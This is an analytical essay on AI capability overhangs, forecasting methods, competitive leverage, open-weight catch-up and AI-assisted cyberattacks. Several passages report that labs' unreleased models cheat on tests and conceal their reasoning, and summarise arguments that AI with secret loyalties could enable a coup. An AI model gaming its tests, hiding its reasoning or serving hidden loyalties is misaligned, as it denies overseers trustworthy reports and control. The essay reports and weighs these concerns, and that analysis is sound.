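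The amount of code researchers produce can therefore be a poor guide to their progress. Thomas Kwa considers a case in which other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of researchers' time, producing code instantly would at most double their research output, which would require only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much code, most of the extra must be code they would not have bothered to write before.

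METR has seen no sign that a shortage of computation, data or new methods will stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

### Tools that help build better tools

As Drexler expected, AI tools now speed up the research that produces their successors. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If each generation of tools makes research s times faster, but the next generation takes d times as much work, then each generation takes

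d / s

times as long to develop as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and s is 1.5. If d is 1.2, the next generations take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. If d is 1.5, every generation takes 12 months. If d is 2, the following ones take 16 and then 21 months, so progress slows even though the tools keep getting better.

The intervals between generations could not keep shrinking forever, because building chips and power stations takes time. But even a few shorter intervals would make a large difference to a forecast that assumes a constant rate of progress.

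Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models of this feedback. In one, from the AI Futures Project, better choice of experiments alone can cause runaway progress, in which each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last. This happened in 51 per cent of simulations with the project's own figures and in 88 per cent with the rate from *TasteVal*.

In the other model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 17 per cent. They estimated about 9 per cent from the gains that people report, which is below this threshold, but they left out the choice of experiments. According to *TasteVal*, each extra point also makes experimental computation go about 16 per cent further. Including this takes progress past the threshold for most of the values that Cunningham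 and colleagues consider plausible.

That result assumes that AI runs all of a company's experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still pays human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of those values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that models are improving as fast at directing a company's huge parallel experiments as at running one experiment at a time on a single chip.

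## When a tool gives its owner an advantage over others

A company whose AI tools speed up its research gets more done, but it pulls ahead of its competitors only if their tools help them less. The leverage discussed so far is absolute, meaning it compares an owner's results with and without the tool. Relative leverage is the owner's absolute leverage divided by its competitors' absolute leverage.

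Suppose two equal firms share a market in proportion to their output. If both double their output, each still has half the market. If only one does, its share rises to two thirds. An owner that starts with a share s and has a relative leverage of r ends up with

new share = (s × r) / (s × r + 1 − s)

If a firm with 1 per cent of the market doubles its output while its competitors' output stays the same, its share rises to just under 2 per cent. It would need a relative leverage of 99 to reach half the market. The formula does not fit winner-take-all contests. If two drug companies are racing to patent the same molecule, being a week faster can decide which one gets the patent.

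A firm's lead lasts after a rival gets the same tool only if the extra output accumulates. Suppose two firms each make 100 units a month without the tool and 200 with it, and the second firm gets it four months after the first. The first firm is then 400 units ahead. If the units are restaurant meals, the firms return to equal shares and the lead ends. If they are discoveries that the first firm can keep to itself, it still has the extra 400, though they matter less as both firms make more. After two years, the first firm has made 4,800 of the 9,200 discoveries, or 52 per cent.

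### Models that outsiders cannot use

The most obvious way to gain an advantage over rivals is to have a stronger model that they cannot get. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, but gave it to more than 40 organisations. Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). That estimate now looks too long, because the UK AI Security Institute says that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

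AI companies also use models they never intend to sell. In August Anthropic described one called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but a smaller step forward than Mythos. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was also unreleased, and was more powerful than the company's new Astra model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

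By late November the gap seemed to have grown. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*), though neither company has published a measurement of the difference.

The companies may not be able to use all of this ability. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays worries from the same Axios report that training can teach models to cheat on their tests and that the models increasingly conceal their reasoning. An owner who cannot trust a model's work has to spend more time checking it. This problem matters least in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects any false proof, and the best-known achievements of the unreleased models are proofs.

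Holding a model back also costs a company sales. If it sells the model to everyone, its customers gain no advantage over each other, but the company earns money for chips and research. According to Business Today, one compromise under consideration is to offer the strongest models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses.

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to influence who could use some AI models. In June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes this as ending all public access. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

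A bank on the approved list could gain an advantage over one that wasn't, even if both were equally good at using AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) concluded that access had become too valuable to leave to opaque government decisions. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

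These restrictions gave the approved users only a short lead. Fable was on sale again by mid-July, and the companies without access had alternatives. The Hindustan Times article *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictability was encouraging customers to adopt Chinese models.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their lag behind the best closed models shows roughly how long a publicly available closed model gives its users an advantage over people who rely on free models.

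Epoch AI estimated this delay for every day from January to late May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available and looking for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. AISI compared the models' cyber abilities. Mozilla used METR's time horizons, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a cyber estimate from October.

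| Estimate | Ability compared | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's general estimate rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one outright. Even that may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after release, the company has had a seven-month lead over people who use open-weight models.

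A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.7, times as long as open-weight models can. It also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with their time horizon doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

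A more recent article, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that the delay could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to, so they may take longer to match an unreleased model.

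Richer users can keep an advantage even when a model is free to download. Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, and the best model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability. People can rent access instead, but they still pay for each task, on average $2.75 for Fable and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, according to Hindustan Times.

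That difference can also help the owner of a weaker model, who can make many more attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining attempts that let a very small Qwen model perform as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. This works best when the owner can recognise a good answer.

Private data and equipment can give a longer-lasting advantage, because a new public model does not give rivals a company's records or laboratory.

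Rivals may also be slow to use a tool they already have. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies that ignore AI to regret it quickly, as competitors that adopt it gain significant leads. The software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models took less than half that time to match the best closed ones. Many businesses may therefore gain more from starting to reorganise early than from having the best model.

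### What attackers have gained

Attackers and defenders of computer systems are also rivals, and both now use AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools made for testing security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some attackers broke into systems or disrupted services, but exploited no new weaknesses. The change was in how fast and persistently they could work at low cost.

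A tool can give its owner an advantage by making attempts cheap enough to repeat at scale, even if it is no more skilful than a person. An attack is worth attempting if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack on a small business succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and then brings in $50,000, an average of $50 per attempt. A criminal loses money if each attempt takes $500 worth of their time, but profits if software can make the same attempt for $5. Businesses that were never worth attacking then become targets.

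The NCSC had forecast much the same in May 2025. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, and it expected a growing divide between organisations that keep up and those that fall behind (ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). The most exposed organisations are those that have put off basic repairs. The NCSC has warned that AI can find, within minutes, weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years (UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*). But it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

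AI can find new weaknesses even though attack methods are not new. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (Associated Press, via Boston 25 News) describes a rush to fix two critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on. But attackers may have little reason to look for new flaws while old ones still work. In the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of valid accounts (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

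Defenders can benefit from the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI calls this preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. Defenders also have to install the fixes promptly. Epoch AI found in October that an open-weight model could use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw, before users had received the update.

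Attackers are also limited by how much work their people can do. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that an American company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, and the attackers told it to wait until they had capacity.

### Whether exclusive control of AI could bring decisive power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that very capable AI could give a few people, or even one, a large enough advantage to take control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others use. A small group with sole access to AI that surpasses people at strategy,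 persuasion, hacking and weapons design might use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

Drago and Laine describe a slower process that needs no coup. Governments and companies now have reasons to invest in people because they depend on people's work and taxes. If AI does the work, capital and control over AI will matter more, and ordinary people may lose their influence. Drago and Laine compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. They do not think this outcome is inevitable, and want to prevent it partly by spreading AI widely.

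Sceptics reply that power comes much more from accumulated technology, institutions and resources than from intelligence alone. For most of human history, people had brains much like ours but were hunter-gatherers with very little power. A modern human alone among chimpanzees, without tools, could not take control of them by being clever. By the same reasoning, an AI system slightly smarter than people could not overpower a society with armies, factories and laws.

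This is a good argument about one slightly superior system, but an owner could run many copies, as OpenAI did when it put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The copies would not automatically learn from their work. Goemans and colleagues note that today's models are largely static after training, because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. Developers can still use records of the work to train the next model.

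The sceptics' argument is also less reassuring about owners who already have resources. A leading AI company has money, data centres and many customers, and a government has an army as well. Even so, a group with 1 per cent of a country's output would need a relative leverage of 99 to reach half, far more than anyone has measured across a whole organisation. METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, and Sumner's leverage of nearly 70 was on one unusually suitable job. A coup, however, might require control of only a few critical systems.

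Exclusive control would also have to last. Several companies are now close to the frontier, and open-weight models follow within months. A lead could grow if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'. If a company is four months ahead and then advances twice as fast as its nearest rival, it will be 16 months ahead a year later, measured at the rival's pace. If both double their speed instead, the four-month lead shrinks to two months, because the rival needs half as long to reach the leader's current level.

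Nobody seems to know how long a lead has to be to be decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

A plot would also depend on AI systems that reliably do what the plotters want. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees are right that the strongest models cheat and conceal their reasoning, relying on those models would be risky. This obstacle would shrink as developers learned to control the models, unless the same methods also made the models refuse to help with a coup.

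The government's intervention over Fable is some evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic had one of the world's strongest models, but officials could still decide who could use it. This shows that existing institutions are strong, but also how a few officials could come to control access to the strongest AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about such officials as well as the heads of AI companies.

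## How unused ability moves a forecast

Forecasters try to predict how soon someone could use AI to run an insurance office or take over a country. If existing models can do more than tests show, such abilities will arrive earlier than the test results suggest. How much earlier depends on how much ability the tests miss and how fast AI is improving.

### A measure, a trend and a threshold

Many forecasts of AI ability combine a measure, its past growth rate, and a threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for example, introduced METR's time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend to a threshold of one month of human work, or 167 hours, gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

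METR's latest figures give a much earlier date. Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at that rate, so models would cross the threshold around September 2027.

A capability overhang can affect every part of this calculation. The measured level is too low if testers fail to bring out all of a model's ability, and the trend is wrong if the share they miss changes over time. The threshold may be lower than it looks, because good software can split a long project into short pieces. For example, when Sumner moved Bun to another language, no copy of Claude needed a time horizon close to the length of the whole job.

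### How far a constant gap moves the date

Suppose a model's true ability is always k times the measured level. If the measured level doubles every D months, true ability is log₂(k) doublings ahead, and it reaches any threshold earlier by

D × log₂(k) months

If AI's true time horizon is four times the measured one, it is two doublings ahead. At METR's current rate, two doublings take about 7 months, so the one-month threshold would move from September 2027 to around the end of January 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would take 14 months. Hidden ability matters less when progress is fast because the measured level catches up sooner.

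The formula also implies that, at the current rate, unused ability would bring a forecast date forward by three years only if models could already handle tasks about 1,000 times as long as tests show.

Other forecasts measure training computation. They estimate how much of it a model would need for some ability, and when a developer will be able to afford that much. They often use "effective" computation, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computation. If an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of G, and effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, the date moves forward by

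ln(G) / ln(g) years

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied gave more than a fivefold gain. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain is equivalent to about 0.7 years of growth, and a twentyfold gain to about 1.3 years. If it grows fourfold a year, they are equivalent to about 1.2 and 2.2 years. These gains depend on the task, so if a calculator improves a model's arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training would, that does not bring an AI lawyer a year closer.

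The factor k has a similar problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. A model that handles tasks four times as long isn't four times as capable in any general sense. The date formula still works if the threshold is on the same scale as the measure, since k then only represents how far ahead of the measured trend the model is. It fails if a forecaster measures hours of software work but wants to know when AI can manage a company.

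### When the gap grows

A constant gap brings every date forward by the same amount. If the gap is growing, true ability also improves faster than the measured trend. When the measured level doubles every D months and the gap doubles every K months, the doubling time of true ability is given by

1 / (true doubling time) = 1/D + 1/K

If the gap doubles every year, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months is really about 2.8 months. This matters much more for a distant threshold than for a nearby one, where the effect is small. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows how many months models would take to reach longer ones. The last column assumes no gap at the start.

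| Threshold | Measured trend (months) | Constant gap of 4 (months) | Gap that doubles each year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 9.5 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 34.3 | 27.1 | 26.4 |

The growing gap brings the nearest threshold forward by only about 2 months but the furthest by 8, which is more than the constant gap does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi makes a similar point about the forecasters who moved their dates after METR's report on Anthropic, saying that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date of an event.

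It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. It will grow if complicated harnesses help better models more than weaker ones, as Goemans and colleagues think they may, or if testers keep using small token budgets. But if the gap closes on each kind of task and reopens on harder ones, it may widen and narrow around a steady average, which would make forecast dates earlier without changing the long-run trend.

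The gap could also shrink. Measured progress would then be faster than real progress, because testers would be finding more of the ability that was already there. If the gap halved every year, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean that true ability doubled every 5.1 months.

### How accurate the time horizon is

Horizon measurements are so uncertain that a hidden factor of 4 is hard to notice. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current rate.

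Horizon estimates for strong models are uncertain mainly because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) explains that its older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few of them could greatly change a strong model's result. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. METR saw no sign of cheating and suspects that the model was very good at a handful of those tasks.

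METR is also unsure how long the tasks take people. In its January revision of the series, METR (2026) said that people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the times for the rest, and about one in five of those estimates is off by more than a factor of 4. They often overestimated the tasks that look longest, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent reduction would delay a forecast by about two months at the current rate.

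The doubling time depends on the period and on the choice of tasks. METR's January estimates were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A hidden factor of 4 is two doublings, which would take about 13, 9 or 6 months at those rates. Changing the set of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

A forecaster also has to choose how reliable the AI must be. Opus 4.6's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was only a little over an hour, roughly a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent. Since the two horizons have grown at similar rates, requiring 80 per cent rather than 50 delays the date by about a year, which is a bigger change than a hidden factor of 4 makes. But people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with how often people succeed at tasks of the same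 length, and that by this standard they would match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives less weight to its human success rates because the participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage, and some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems by rewarding answers that pass a check, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A forecaster therefore can't assume that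 the 3.6-month doubling applies to such work.

### Counting the same gain twice

Testing methods also improve over time, so the trend in test results already includes some of the gains from better harnesses and more inference compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for each new model, testers choose a harness, which may be a simple loop or a commercial product such as Claude Code. They adjust it on a small set of practice tasks and later check whether the model had enough tokens.

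A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. Suppose this increase combines a factor of 5 from better models with a factor of 2 from better harnesses and longer reasoning. A forecaster who multiplies the tenfold trend by another 2 for next year's harnesses will predict a twentyfold increase, equivalent to a doubling time of 2.8 months. That would be right only if the extra factor came from ability that METR's testers miss, and if the amount they miss doubled each year.

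Gains of this kind have been a large part of recent progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) notes that the best scores rose during 2025 from about 5 to 25 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10 to 25 per cent on FrontierMath, largely without bigger training runs. Some of the improvement came from training models to reason, which changes the model, and some came from longer answers, but a forecast that extends the trend in these scores already includes both.

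In a METR-based forecast, k should therefore be the ability still unused after METR has tuned its harness, which may be small on ordinary software tasks. When METR moved its tests to new software, o3's estimated horizon on the old set of tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, a difference of about one month's progress at the current rate. On the new set of tasks, the old and new software gave almost the same result. Both set-ups were general-purpose, however, and a company that spends months building a harness for one job could gain more.

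Compute-based forecasts can also count the same gain twice. This happens if a forecaster adds the compute-equivalent gain from better prompting and tools to a figure for effective compute growth that already includes it. It also happens if the forecaster raises the estimate of a model's ability because a harness divides up long projects, then lowers the threshold for the same reason.

### The gap between tests and real work

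Some evidence suggests that forecasts need a correction in the other direction, because models do worse at real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares projections of the time horizon with figures from inside AI companies. After Naam allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI systems could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate. The projections were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

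If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI would reach any threshold in OpenAI's own work about 18 months later than the projections imply. Part of the gap arises because the two scales measure different workers' time. METR's figures are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could count as one hour on OpenAI's. A forecaster who applies the whole factor of 33 to a threshold that is also measured in freelancers' hours would predict too late a date.

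OpenAI has published figures on how often agents complete its own research tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the October figures gives a 50 per cent success rate for tasks of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

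Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. This growth matters more than the gap's size. He points out that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or two years at METR's current rate, but if agents improve more slowly at real work than on tests, the delay keeps getting longer. OpenAI's figures at a 50 per cent success rate don't establish whether the gap is growing. They fit a doubling time of about 3.5 to 5 months, depending on the shape of the curve, so agents may be improving as fast at OpenAI's research as on METR's tests or noticeably more slowly.

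### Whether unused ability could arrive all at once

These calculations assume that unused ability becomes available steadily, but the "planning overhang" argument is that it could become available suddenly. Language models became good at planning and forecasting while they were still poor at pursuing goals on their own. The first competent agent could use these models, so it would be much more effective than its own planning ability would suggest. An agent told to make money, for example, could use a first-rate forecasting system to find the business most likely to succeed. That would leave less time to react than people who worried about AI once expected, when they thought the first agents would be weak and improve slowly.

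One response is to restrict agents and keep improving the tools. The planning-overhang argument can instead support building agents sooner and slowing down work on planning tools. If somebody will build agents anyway, this may be safer because less unused ability would build up first. The argument is also a reason to doubt the value of safety research that mainly makes tools more useful, because future agents would benefit from it too.

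Suppose tools can plan projects 16 times as long as agents can carry out. If agents gained the full benefit overnight, their time horizon would double four times at once, which is 14 months of progress at the current rate. If they gained it gradually over a year, combined with ordinary progress, their horizon would double about every 1.6 months. Progress would still be very fast, but people would see it in the first few months of test results and could change their forecasts and precautions.

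So far the change has been closer to the gradual version. Companies built agents from the same models that answered questions, and released those agents while they were still unreliable. Each new model therefore improved planning and acting together, and planning ability had little time to build up before agents could use it. Gradual release spreads the change out without making it smaller, and does so only while companies keep releasing their models. If a company holds back a model for a year, outsiders see a year of progress all at once when it comes out, even though the company's staff saw it arrive in small steps.

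A jump in results also doesn't prove that hidden ability has been unlocked, because a small gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent. Some apparent jumps may be chance. The best measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, but the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

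### Why adoption forecasts can move the other way

Unused ability can move a forecast of AI capability earlier and a forecast of its economic effects later. Suppose tests suggest that AI will be able to handle insurance claims in 2027. If there is an elicitation gap, meaning that the tests do not bring out everything AI can do, it could have this ability earlier, perhaps in 2026. If there is also a use gap, most insurers will not be using AI to handle claims even in 2027, so a forecaster who expects savings as soon as AI has the ability will predict them too early.

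A record score on a test does little to close the use gap. Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, but *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that this alone will not persuade American companies to hand over control. Heavy users can also pull further ahead even as everyone else uses AI more. Between September and October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rose by 62 per cent, while use at the 90th percentile rose by 105 per cent. Spending at the 90th percentile went from about 7.6 times the median to 9.6 times.

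It helps to measure the use gap as a delay. Suppose a company uses AI as well as the best users did two years ago. If it stays two years behind, it improves as fast as they did. If it cuts the delay to one year over the next 12 months, it makes two years of progress in one. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the length of task it can hand over would then grow about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If the delay grows to 30 months over the same period, the company makes only six months of progress, and the length of task grows about threefold.

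The economy could catch up in the same way without better models. If AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it, raising its share of working hours from 4 to 20 per cent would raise the output gain from about 1 to 5 per cent. Spread over ten years, that increase would add 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences. Over two years, it would add 2 points a year, roughly doubling the growth rate of a typical rich country. A forecaster who assumes adoption will continue at its present slow pace would miss such a catch-up.

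Better elicitation may do little to bring adoption dates forward. If an insurer needs three years to change its contracts, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator, learning that the model was ready seven months earlier speeds adoption only if the insurer also starts those changes earlier. A forecast based on how quickly insurers adopted earlier software already includes such delays, so adding them again would make the forecast date too late.

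## Whether past forecasts underestimated AI tools

We can test whether AI tools are more powerful than people assumed only where they recorded dated forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Interpreting a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

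A forecast can be too low because the forecaster underestimated the models, underestimated what people would add to them, or misjudged how quickly others would use the resulting tools. Todd's own forecast shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. In March 2025 he expected initial training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents to keep driving progress. The last two are largely non-model gains, so he knew about such gains. All four kept working, but his figures for the end of 2026 were still too low.

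### Test scores

Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated them the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

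The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90 per cent range from 2035 to 2120, and the median expert said 2046 (Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

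Nobody can fully score a forecast for 2060 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters (per cent) | AI experts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
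| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3 per cent chance that all four results would happen, because that was the lowest probability they gave to any one of them. If the results were independent, the chance would be about 3 in 100,000, but they aren't, since a better language model helps with each.

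The participants expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their assumptions were hardly common ones. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

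| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. However, the many models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87 per cent of the problems, counting each problem that any of them solved. The forecast was therefore close to what the models could do together with many attempts and a perfect way to pick the right answer, but no single system reached it.

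A more recent forecasting error seems to have come from using an old growth rate. In April 2026 the best AI model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

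The forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate in early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, which would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours. Forecasters could have made the mistake of using the older, slower rate whether they thought models or harnesses mattered more.

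Forecasts about famous mathematics problems are harder to judge. In August and September 2025, experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance by 2030 (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025)). OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But for the forecast, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. This solution therefore can't count by 2027, though it may by 2030.

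Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, gave only a 2 per cent chance for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 per cent for 2030 (the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Other participants gave low figures because they doubted that language models could produce deep new ideas. Many optimists thought that modest improvements to existing models would be enough, especially with proof checkers and help from mathematicians. OpenAI's success fits their view, but OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model as well as thousands of agents, so the result doesn't show how much the set-up contributed.

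### The parameter that biological anchors got wrong

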